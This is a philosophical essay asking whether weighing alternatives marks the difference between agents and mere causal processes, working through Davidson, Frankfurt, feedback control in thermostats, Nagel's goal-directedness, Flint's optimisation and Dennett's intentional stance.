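# Agents and mere causal processes: is weighing alternatives the mark of agency?

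## The question and the cases that test it

An agent does things, rather than merely having things happen to it or through it. A person crossing a road is an agent, but a stone rolling downhill is a mere causal process, which can have effects, such as denting a fence, without acting. Since the same laws of physics cover both, the difference presumably lies in how the person works or in how observers describe her. One popular proposal is that agents weigh alternatives, meaning that they represent several things they could do, work out what each would bring about, and pick one on that basis. Rival accounts appeal to feedback, goals, or the way living things keep themselves going.

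Everyone knows from experience the difference between what they do and what happens to them. *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (Ferrero 2022) includes being knocked over by a gust of wind, having a nosebleed and falling asleep among the things that happen to you. Getting back up and building a house are things you do. The difference also affects how people respond to what they encounter. They dodge a chasing dog differently from a flying ball, and only a human pursuer owes them a justification. Being an agent is a capacity, so an agent can be passive for a while. If a spasm jerks your arm, you are still an agent, but not the agent of that movement.

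The grammar of a sentence doesn't settle whether it describes an action. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that "I drugged the sentry" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, though only the drugging is something the speaker did. Even the same sentence can describe an action in one case and not in another. Davidson (1971), in *Agency*, describes three people who spill their coffee: one means to, one means to empty the cup but thinks it holds tea, and one has his hand jiggled by a neighbour. "He spilled the coffee" is true of all three, but the man whose hand was jiggled did not act.

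### A broad and a narrow sense of "agent"

Chemists talk of cleaning agents and doctors of analgesic agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes that in this very broad sense agency is virtually everywhere, because things that stand in causal relations act on one another. Alvarez and Hyman (1998) defend the broad usage in *Agents and their Actions*. They hold that an agent is something that makes things happen, so oxygen is an agent when it rusts iron, and acid is an agent when it dissolves zinc. Richard Taylor had objected that it never makes sense to say it is "up to" the acid whether the zinc dissolves. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid cannot choose whether to exercise its power, not that it lacks the power.

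That may well be right about the English word. But Alvarez and Hyman also grant that the acid differs from the man who drops the zinc into it, since he can choose whether to do so, and can choose for a reason. They call this a difference between two kinds of agent. We then still have to ask what distinguishes the man's kind from the acid's, which was the original question. If agency is only making things happen, the sun is an agent when it burns your skin and vinegar is one when it curdles milk. Ferrero considers this sense of agency too broad to capture the contrast people had in mind.

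The narrow sense is the one most philosophers use. Its modern form, the "standard conception" of agency, goes back to Davidson and to Elizabeth Anscombe, and on it an agent is a being that can act intentionally and for reasons. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?'" applies, namely the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. (The relevant sense is hard to pin down, as she knew. "Because I was startled" answers the question why someone knocked a cup off a table, and it doesn't give her reason for doing so.)

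Davidson extended the idea to things people do by mistake. He proposed that a person is the agent of an event if and only if some description of what she did makes it true that she did it intentionally. Suppose a naval officer presses a button to summon a steward with tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. He is the agent of the sinking because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent.

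The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out Davidson's early view, on which a reason is a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. Davidson added that a person acts for a reason only if the desire and belief cause the action. Larry might also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, but still be going only for the haircut. The haircut is his actual reason because that desire and belief caused him to go. Adding this causal requirement to the standard conception gives what philosophers call the standard theory.

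All of this starts from adult humans. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the beliefs and desires in question, which would exclude dogs and infants. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from intentional human action makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

### The deliberative account

On the deliberative account, a system is an agent if and only if it represents its options (the things it could do in the situation), predicts what each would bring about, and selects among them on that basis. This definition doesn't mention language, so it seems to apply more widely than accounts that do, and a machine might qualify.

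Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, spell out a version in three conditions. An agent can build a world model, meaning an internal structure from which it can predict how its surroundings will respond to what it does. It can use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions. And it can reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent likes an outcome. Their example is a person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She puts the chance of rain at 0.8. Getting wet counts −10 for her and the exercise counts +5, so a wet walk is worth −5 and a dry one +5, and the expected utility of walking is

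(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3.

If the bus scores better than −3, she should take the bus. To get these scores, she needs to run a separate copy of her model of the world for each option, one with herself walking and one with herself on the bus.

Adlam and colleagues do not assume that people really do this arithmetic, and they offer their conditions only as necessary for one of several important concepts of agency. Others defend the stronger "if and only if" claim. In a discussion under Salamon's *Decision theory* on the forum LessWrong, one participant defines an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences.

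The deliberative account is more demanding than the standard conception in one respect, since a deliberator needs more than one option. On the standard conception, Larry needs only one desire and one belief to go to Gus for a reason. He need not have considered another barber or staying at home.

The idea that an agent weighs alternatives contains three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that the agent *has* options, so that more than one thing is open to it. The second is that it *represents and compares* them. The third is that its behaviour *depends* on what the options would bring about, so that it would act differently if the consequences were different.

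The commuter example shows that comparing options is different from having them, and from behaving in a way that depends on consequences. If a strike has stopped every bus and she hasn't heard, she compares the bus with walking, though she can't take the bus. If a tram runs down the next street and she has never noticed it, she has an option she never compares with the others. Perhaps she drifted from the bus to walking over several months because the bus kept making her late, and never once thought the matter over. Her behaviour then depends on consequences without any comparing. Or she might weigh the two at length each morning and walk regardless of the result, so that nothing depends on her comparison.

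The LessWrong definition is about comparing alternatives. *Discovering Agents*, a paper on the causal modelling of AI systems, defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule that fixes what a system does for each input) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition describes dependence on consequences and doesn't mention inner comparison, so showing that a system changes course when consequences change is not enough to show that it compares anything.

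### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for agency if every agent meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is an agent. The deliberative account claims that weighing alternatives is both, so it can be challenged on either claim. A critic needs a clear case of an agent that weighs nothing to show that weighing isn't necessary. To show that it isn't sufficient, she needs something that represents options, predicts their outcomes and selects accordingly, but is clearly not an agent.

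The older debate shows what each kind of counterexample looks like. Davidson first considered whether the mark of an action is that it is intentional. But a man who deliberately spills his drink, believing his coffee to be tea, has acted even though he did not spill *coffee* intentionally, so the mark is not necessary. Davidson therefore revised it to "intentional under some description".

The question of sufficiency arises for the simple causal theory, on which a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states cause it. Davidson himself gave a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the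 desire, but he didn't let go on purpose. One family of repairs requires that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's movement fails this requirement because his hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier. The requirement is related to the dependence claim, and it suggests that having the right representations is not enough for action unless they continue to guide what the body does.

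In 1978, Harry Frankfurt used spiders to argue that agency does not require intention. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstruct his reasoning. There is a difference between what a spider does and what merely happens to it, and the same difference exists in human lives. Spiders have no intentions, so the difference cannot consist in intention, for spiders or for people. Spiders do not deliberate either, so the same argument seems to show equally well that agency does not require deliberation.

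The argument is valid, so a defender has to reject a premise. She might argue that spiders do compare things, which is a question for biologists. Or she might deny that the two contrasts are the same, and say that deliberative agency is one kind of agency and the spider's is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply on behalf of the standard theory, and it is a respectable one. But if spiders are agents of a simpler kind, then weighing alternatives separates some agents from others and no longer marks the line between agents and mere causal processes.

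A counterexample counts against a theory of agency only if people agree about the case before they hear the theory. Ferrero lists sneezes and compulsive behaviour as borderline, so how a theory classifies them is not a good reason to abandon it. The opposite danger is defending a theory by redefining "agency" whenever a case contradicts it. Davidson admitted that his own search for a mark of action risked "disguised linguistic legislation".

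### Three uses of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. Counterfactuals are common in discussions of agency, where they serve three purposes.

A thrown stone would have fallen faster in a vacuum. This follows from the laws of motion and the drag of the air, and similar facts hold for anything that obeys laws. A commuter at her front door, by contrast, thinks "if I take the bus, I'll be late". She is predicting what an act would do before she acts. That evening, knowing how the day went, she may think "if I had taken the bus, I would have been on time". She is then considering what a different act would have done.

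The deliberative account depends on the forecast. Looking back comes too late to guide the choice in question, though it may help with the next one, and lawful facts like those about the stone hold for everything, so they can't distinguish agents from other things. Silas Barta raised this last worry in the discussion under *Decision theory*. A planet "could" go elsewhere if other bodies had different positions and masses, and it "should" move according to the law of gravitation, so he asked what it would mean for something *not* to be an agent of the could-and-should sort. The reply was that one has to look at the internal dynamics, and that no computation in a planet evaluates several possible choices. Another participant added that physicists can write the same orbit as the maximum or minimum of many different functions, and nothing singles out one of them as what the planet prefers.

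The reply seems correct to me as far as it goes. The commuter's forecasts are inside the commuter, whereas the counterfactuals are only true of the planet. The reply also removes the puzzle of how an option that nobody takes, and that therefore never exists, can influence anything. The influence comes from the representation of the option, which is as real as any other state of a brain or a computer. The exchange left open how to tell whether something inside an arbitrary physical system counts as evaluating choices. One participant said he knew of no way to make that judgment precise.

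The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a three-rung ladder, on which the different uses of "counterfactual" can be placed. The bottom rung is association, P(*y* | *x*), which is how likely *y* is given that one sees *x*. The middle rung is intervention, P(*y* | do(*x*)), which is how likely *y* is if one sets *X* to *x* from outside, as an experimenter would. The top rung is counterfactuals in Pearl's strict sense, which concern what would have happened to *Y* if *X* had been different, given that *x* and *y* actually occurred. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives a medical example for each rung, in order. What does a symptom tell us about the disease? If I take aspirin, will my headache go? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? Answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one.

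The commuter's forecast is on the middle rung, so in Pearl's vocabulary it isn't a counterfactual. Her look back is on the top rung, and so is the remark about the stone, since the stone actually fell through air. But the ladder sorts questions, and a physicist asks the question about the stone.

The bottom rung is not enough for deliberation. Suppose the commuter oversleeps on 40 of 100 mornings and usually takes the bus when she does.

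| | Bus: late / total | Walk: late / total |
|---|---|---|
| Overslept | 18 / 36 | 4 / 4 |
| Woke on time | 0 / 4 | 7 / 56 |
| All mornings | 18 / 40 (45%) | 11 / 60 (18%) |

The bus is the safer choice on either sort of morning, even though taking it is associated with being late. If she took the bus every day, she would be late 20% of the time (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0%), and if she walked every day, she would be late 47.5% of the time (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 12.5%). These figures assume that nothing besides oversleeping affects both her choice and her punctuality. An agent that chooses by consequences needs to know the bus's effect on lateness, which the raw record mixes up with the effect of the kind of morning on which she takes it.

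### Five cases

Five cases recur in arguments about whether weighing alternatives is the mark of agency. A thrown stone follows a path determined by the throw, gravity and the air. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warm enough. A spider spins a web that catches its prey. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes a chess program that searches far ahead and outputs moves based on the expected results of those moves and of the opponent's replies. Natural selection, in which variants that reproduce more become more common, produced the spider over millions of years.

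## Feedback control: pursuing a target without comparing options

### How a thermostat works

The thermostat is the easiest of the five cases to take apart completely. Suppose its target is 20 °C. It turns the heating on when the room falls below 19.5 °C, turns it off when the room rises above 20.5 °C, and in between leaves the heating as it was. (With a single switching point at exactly 20 °C, the heating would click on and off all day.)

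Suppose also that the heater could warm the room by 4.5 °C an hour if no heat escaped, and that the room loses 1.5 °C an hour to the cold street. With the heating on, the room warms by 3 °C an hour. If the room starts at 18 °C, the heating comes on and runs for 50 minutes. It goes off when the room reaches 20.5 °C. The room cools for 40 minutes, back to 19.5 °C, then the heating runs for 20 minutes and the cycle starts again.

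Then someone opens a window and the loss doubles to 3 °C an hour. The room now cools from 20.5 °C to 19.5 °C in 20 minutes and takes 40 minutes to warm back up. The heating runs two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, which keeps the room within the same limits. The thermostat can't detect the open window, but it doesn't need to, because it responds to the temperature, which the window affects. This is feedback control, in which the gap between a measured state and a target drives a correction.

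The thermostat has a target and two possible outputs, but no part of it holds a value for the temperature the room would reach with the heating on or with it off. It compares the present reading with two fixed numbers, but that isn't a comparison of options.

A thermostat that weighed alternatives would need more parts than an ordinary one. Every ten minutes it might predict that heating would raise the temperature by 0.5 °C and not heating would lower it by 0.25 °C, then pick the result closer to 20 °C. At 19.8 °C, heating would lead to 20.3 °C and not heating to 19.55 °C, so it heats. At 20 °C the forecasts are 20.5 °C and 19.75 °C, so it doesn't. This device predicts and compares, but a plain switch that checked the room every ten minutes and heated whenever it was below 19.875 °C would make the same choices. The two would choose differently only if the forecasting device could revise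 its forecasts, for instance after the heater started to cool the room.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used feedback to explain what purpose is in both machines and animals. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from an aircraft's track where the aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

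They classified behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring its internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive otherwise, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal determines what the object does next.

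Not every machine has a purpose in this sense. A clock runs in an orderly way, but there is no final condition towards which it moves. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun will fire just as well at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is different, since its own workings keep correcting its course towards the ship. (Whether the goal is really the torpedo's or its makers' is a further matter.)

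The proposal answered an old objection to teleology, or explanation by purposes. Such explanations seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect, as if the room's being warm at eight o'clock caused the heating to turn on at seven. On the feedback account, the thermostat responds at each moment to the current gap between the room's temperature and the target, so no future state has to be a cause.

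Feedback also plays a part in human action. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients seem normal at rest, but when one carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A light-seeking machine fails in the same way when it overshoots its target and then overshoots again while correcting. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

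"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) notes that when you lift a glass of water, you select the purpose but not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically. Feedback explains how the glass gets to your mouth, but not how you settled on drinking rather than, say, watering a plant. Nothing in a thermostat corresponds to settling on a purpose, because a person sets its target temperature.

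"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" distinguishes feedback that involves prediction from feedback that doesn't. An amoeba follows a moving source without anticipating where it will go, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes "second-order" prediction, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. A thermostat, like the amoeba, doesn't predict. But predicting doesn't amount to comparing options, since a cat could extrapolate the mouse's path and run to meet it without considering any other route. The stone-thrower comes closer to comparing options because she has to foresee what her own throw would do, though she might foresee only one throw.

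It is disputed whether purposeful behaviour needs feedback at all. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from its eyes could reach its muscles in time to alter the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, though they also held that all purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal at some time, which for the snake would be before the strike. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the biologist Ernst Mayr thought feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise, but that the process is goal-directed because an evolved program guides it towards an endpoint. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that a program also controls the knee jerk, which doesn't seem to be directed at any goal.

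### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the 1943 definitions admit far too much. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object is "behaving" if other things move around it. They also leave "correlation" undefined. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated whenever they are related to each other in some way, and nearly every process ends with something related to something else. For example, a firework carries its own fuel and lands in a definite position relative to somebody's roof, but hitting the roof was not its purpose.

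A feedback requirement would exclude the firework, because nothing corrects its flight. So this objection is stronger against the broad definition of purpose than against the narrower notion of behaviour under feedback control.

Taylor's other main objection, which is more fundamental, is that a purpose can concern something that doesn't exist. Someone may spend years digging for treasure that nobody buried, and her digging is as purposeful as any. But she can't reach a final condition that relates her to the treasure, and no signals from it can correct her course.

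A feedback theorist can answer this by locating the goal inside the system. With a setting and a thermometer, the thermostat can pursue a room temperature of 20 °C even if no room at that temperature exists. It would keep heating a house whose heater was too weak ever to reach the setting. The digger might likewise have an internal standard, such as having the treasure in her hands, that her situation never meets. This seems to be a good answer, but it makes the theory depend on an internal state that represents how things should be, and the original theory was supposed to ignore what is inside the system. It also moves the theory towards Taylor's own view, on which purposeful behaviour comes from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

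Rosenblueth and Wiener, two of the original three, replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their original paper. Their reply describes a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down, a case that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. They ask what important difference it will make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human being or a mechanism with sensors and controls.

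Whether a person or a mechanism is driving may make no difference to predicting where the car will go in the next few seconds, and the man it is chasing should jump in either case. But the human driver could have asked herself whether to run him down at all, and she may still change her mind and brake. If the mechanism can only close the distance, it differs from her in exactly the respect that matters on the deliberative account, and a few seconds of pursuit won't reveal the difference.

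### A thermostat and a marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl also returns to its old state after a push. Wherever it starts in the bowl, it rolls back and forth for a while and settles at the bottom. Hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to get there.

This is a problem for Nagel, who argued that whether a system is goal-directed depends on how its parts are organised. He identified two marks of goal-directedness. A system is *plastic* if it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistent* if it adjusts to stay on course when something disturbs it. His example was human blood, which stays at about 90% water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it into the blood, each at a rate that depends on the current level. The thermostat is plastic and persistent too, but so is the marble. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*,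 calls this the equilibrium problem, because it arises for almost anything that settles into a steady state. Nagel admitted that a concept of goal-directedness that covered all such things would be superfluous.

Nagel therefore added a third condition, that the disturbance and the correction in a goal-directed system must be independent of each other except insofar as the system itself links them. A Watt governor, for example, regulates a steam engine with two weighted arms that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread apart and reduce the supply of steam. If you disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread, because the linkage, rather than a law of nature, connects the two. But with the marble, gravity alone seems to link the disturbance to the correction.

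Bedau replies that it doesn't. If you smash the bowl, nothing returns the marble to its old place, so the marble's return depends on the arrangement of parts just as the engine's steady speed does. Demanding more complexity doesn't help either. Bedau hangs a pendulum from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, then puts a magnet under a steel bob so that two independent forces restore it, but it is still just a pendulum.

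He himself suggests that the behaviour has to be *good* for something. An animal might keep its balance using an organ in which a marble-like object sits inside a bowl-like one. The marble moves as it would in any other bowl, but its movements now benefit the animal, and they belong to a goal-directed system. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath. The whirlpool would disappear without water, but it has no interests.

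This may explain why people speak of goals in only some of these cases, but it is less helpful with agency. A builder who puts a marble in a bowl to check whether a floor is level benefits from what the marble does, but that doesn't make the marble any more of an agent. And on Bedau's view, governors and thermostats qualify because they benefit the people who use them, which is as much a fact about the users as about the devices.

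Nagel once doubted that there was always an objective difference between goal-directed processes and others. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, since each was on its way to its "natural place". People stopped classifying them that way once they had better physics, and the same might happen with some systems that now seem to have goals.

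A more recent definition includes the marble. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a much larger set, and that continues to do so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley meets this definition, but a satellite in orbit does not, because after a push it settles into a different orbit instead of returning to the old one.

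Flint's definition applies to a whole system, such as the room together with the heater and the thermostat, without dividing it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. This seems right for the marble, since neither the marble nor the bowl is the one responsible. But it also leaves open which part of a system, if any, is an agent. Someone who wants to say that the thermostat controls the room, rather than the reverse, needs a reason that the definition doesn't provide.

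Flint does distinguish the two cases by how easily one can change the target. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place, while no tiny change to a ball will make it settle somewhere else in the valley. The thermostat resembles the robot here, because you can turn the dial to 17 °C without changing anything else about the device. To give the marble a new resting place, you have to reshape or tilt the bowl. This kind of control dates back to at least 1624, when a French scholar reported that the inventor Cornelis Drebbel had built a furnace that would keep a fire at any heat desired.

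The thermostat also has a sensor whose signal switches a separate energy supply. The marble gets its energy from the push and from gravity, so it is passive under the 1943 classification. But an energy source alone doesn't make the difference, since a candle flame burns its own wax and recovers its shape after a puff of air, and it has no target. Unlike the marble and the flame, the thermostat has a measurement that controls the correction through an adjustable setting.

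You can find out what a feedback system is regulating by changing what it measures. If you hold a candle under the thermostat, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, which shows that the device was regulating the temperature at its sensor. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a similar experiment for plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Varying an artificial light could show that they are keeping the light around them constant. Okasha adds that the benefit to the plankton probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in avoiding predators, so you may correctly identify what a creature regulates and still not know what the behaviour is good for.

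So the difference between a thermostat and a marble is real and can be investigated. But it is a difference in how the correction comes about, and it doesn't require the thermostat to represent any alternatives.

### Whether thermostats have beliefs

Perhaps the thermostat represents more than it seems to. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats. A simple one can have three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. It also has a goal, which is that the room should be OK. McCarthy granted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat. He thought that such a simple case makes it clearer what ascribing a belief amounts to, and that the same practice becomes useful with machines whose workings are too complicated to follow. (The philosopher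 Daniel Dennett likewise ties belief to success in predicting behaviour.)

John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats is false. He added that real beliefs can be true or false, strong or weak, anxious or secure, and that nothing about a thermostat suggests it could have such beliefs.

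Searle argues by counterexample, and his premise is hard to fault as a report of what most people think about thermostats. But the argument is less effective against McCarthy than it looks, because McCarthy had specified which three beliefs he meant and which physical states they corresponded to, and he wasn't claiming that the thermostat could be anxious about the room. Their disagreement is then largely about whether such simple states should be called "beliefs".

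What the three beliefs are about matters more for the question of agency. When Larry went to the barber for a reason, he had a belief about how to get what he wanted. Even on McCarthy's generous description, the thermostat believes only that the room is too cold, and has no belief that turning on the heating would warm it. The wiring makes the heating come on when the room is too cold, and the person who wired it had the belief about what heaters do. So you can side with McCarthy against Searle and still deny that the thermostat acts for a reason, or that it has considered what would happen if it left the heating off.

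### Guidance

An example in Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) suggests that a creature can have agency without reasons or deliberation. It compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings he has tied to them. Only the first spider is making the movements, even though the second spider's legs do the same things with the same results.

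Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to look for the difference in what happened beforehand, as causal theories do. A person acts, on his view, when her movements are under her guidance *while* they are going on. And guidance needn't involve any actual steering. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be happy with its speed and direction and never touch the controls. The car is still moving under her guidance, because she is ready to intervene if necessary and able to do so. (The 1943 energy rule would call the car's movement passive, since gravity supplies all the energy. It explicitly puts the soaring flight of a bird in the passive class, and it seems odd to deny that a soaring bird is doing anything.)

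Frankfurt's account clearly resembles feedback control. He says the mechanisms that guide a movement would compensate if something threatened to push it off course. But he doesn't think such regulation is enough for action. When the light fades, your pupils dilate, and a mechanism guides the dilation so that the right amount of light reaches the retina. Frankfurt calls this movement purposive, but it isn't something you do, because the guidance comes from a mechanism in you rather than from you. He says much the same about a spider's digestion.

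If this is right, guidance requires no comparison of options. The coasting driver may be thinking only about the music on the radio. The movement is hers because of how she *would* respond if the car drifted towards the verge. This is a form of the dependence claim from the first section.

Guidance may still require the driver to have alternatives, such as being able to brake. If the brakes and steering had failed without her noticing, it is doubtful that she would be guiding the car. This is awkward for Frankfurt, who argued in 1969 that a person can be morally responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that the two views are incompatible, because Frankfurt's 1969 example works only if one does not understand action as guidance. Even if Di Nucci is right, guidance would involve having options, which does not require comparing them.

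The striking snake poses a different problem for the appeal to guidance. Nothing can correct the strike once it has started, so the snake isn't guiding it as the driver guides the car. Yet it would be strange to say that the strike merely happens to the snake. A defender of guidance could reply that the relevant action is the whole hunt, in which the snake approaches, takes aim, and strikes again if it misses. That is plausible for a hunt, but it would be harder to say about a very fast movement that an animal makes only once.

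On a mild afternoon, when the room stays at 20 °C without heating, a thermostat resembles the driver coasting downhill, because it is ready to intervene if needed. The case of the strings also has a parallel. If somebody holds the switch down and lets it up in the usual pattern, the heating goes on and off as before and the room stays just as warm, but the thermostat is no longer regulating anything. This contrast between what the thermostat controls and what merely happens to it looks uncomfortably like the contrast between the two spiders.

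Frankfurt could reply that the thermostat is like the pupil, in that a mechanism does the guiding and not an agent. This is probably right, but he excludes the pupil because its guidance belongs to a mechanism in the person and not to the person herself, and that reason presupposes a person. A thermostat on a wall isn't part of a larger creature, so the contrast doesn't apply to it. To exclude the thermostat, Frankfurt needs to explain what makes guidance belong to a whole system, and he offers no test for this. He could point out that a walking spider coordinates eight legs with what it senses of the ground and its prey, whereas the thermostat has one sensor and one switch. But that is a difference of degree, and it would be much smaller for a building's control system with hundreds of sensors and valves.

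So guidance gives a good account of which movements are an agent's own, provided we already know it is an agent. This offers some encouragement to defenders of the deliberative account, who can explain why the thermostat isn't an agent. It never represents what would happen if it did something else. But the same test applies to the spider, which passes only if spiders really do compare options.

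## Explaining a system by its goals or by its mechanism

Frankfurt never explained what makes guidance belong to a whole system rather than to a mechanism inside it. Daniel Dennett starts instead from how observers predict a system's behavior. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational chooser is a good way to predict what it will do. If he is right, a spider could have beliefs and desires whether or not anything inside it compares options.

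### Predicting by assuming rationality

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, you work it out from the thing's materials, the forces on it and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, you have to go back to physics.)

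You take the *intentional stance* when you treat a system as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it could have noticed, and what it ought to want, which for a person normally includes food, comfort and staying alive. You then predict that it will do whatever would be reasonable for someone with those beliefs and desires. If you attribute a false belief or a strange desire to it, you need a special explanation of where that came from, such as a lie somebody told.

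For example, suppose you overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. You can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. To make the same prediction from the physical stance, you would need to trace an enormous number of interactions, including the braking that prevented a crash at an intersection five miles away.

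The stance can be useful even when it doesn't let you predict the exact action. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering. You can't be sure which of these a good player will choose, but you can rule out nearly all the others.

Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable in this way is a true believer, and that there is nothing more to being one. He applies the strategy even to clams, trees and lightning. In his examples, a clam keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and gardeners in places with late storms should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but can be tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett grants that some of these attributions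 may be metaphors or outright frauds, but points out that the strategy works a little even in the worst cases.

This invites the objection that everything is an intentional system. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict correctly that it will stay put. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no predictions that we didn't have without it.

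The thermostat is harder to classify. Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, calls it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. You can describe it by its mechanism, as something that turns on the heating when the room is too cold, or by its goal, as something that keeps the room near 20 °C. Both descriptions are short and predict well, so neither has a clear advantage.

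In *True Believers*, Dennett adds that very little about a thermostat makes its states concern heat in particular. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment. He then imagines giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, so it becomes clearer what its beliefs are about. Dennett thinks there is no particular point in this series at which real representation begins.

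Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that explaining a system by its goals is justified when the goals unify behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else. They belong together because in each case the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. With a thermostat, one mechanism already explains every occasion on which it "wants" the room warmer, so mentioning the goal unifies nothing further.

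### Whether the patterns are real

If we attribute beliefs only because we can't predict behavior from physics, then whether someone has beliefs seems to depend on how clever her observers are. Robert Nozick made this point by imagining Martians who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They predict everything we do by tracking particles and never need to think of us as wanting anything.

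Dennett replies that the Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors and still miss a real pattern. They would miss it unless they realised that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and that the effect on the market would have been the same. You are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would work is an objective matter.

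Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every data point, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. For example, transmitting a picture made of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list.

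One of his examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can carry out any computation, including playing chess. If an arrangement were playing White, you could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by looking for White's best move. The second method could fail, since the program might play badly or stray cells might wreck the machine, but it takes far less calculation.

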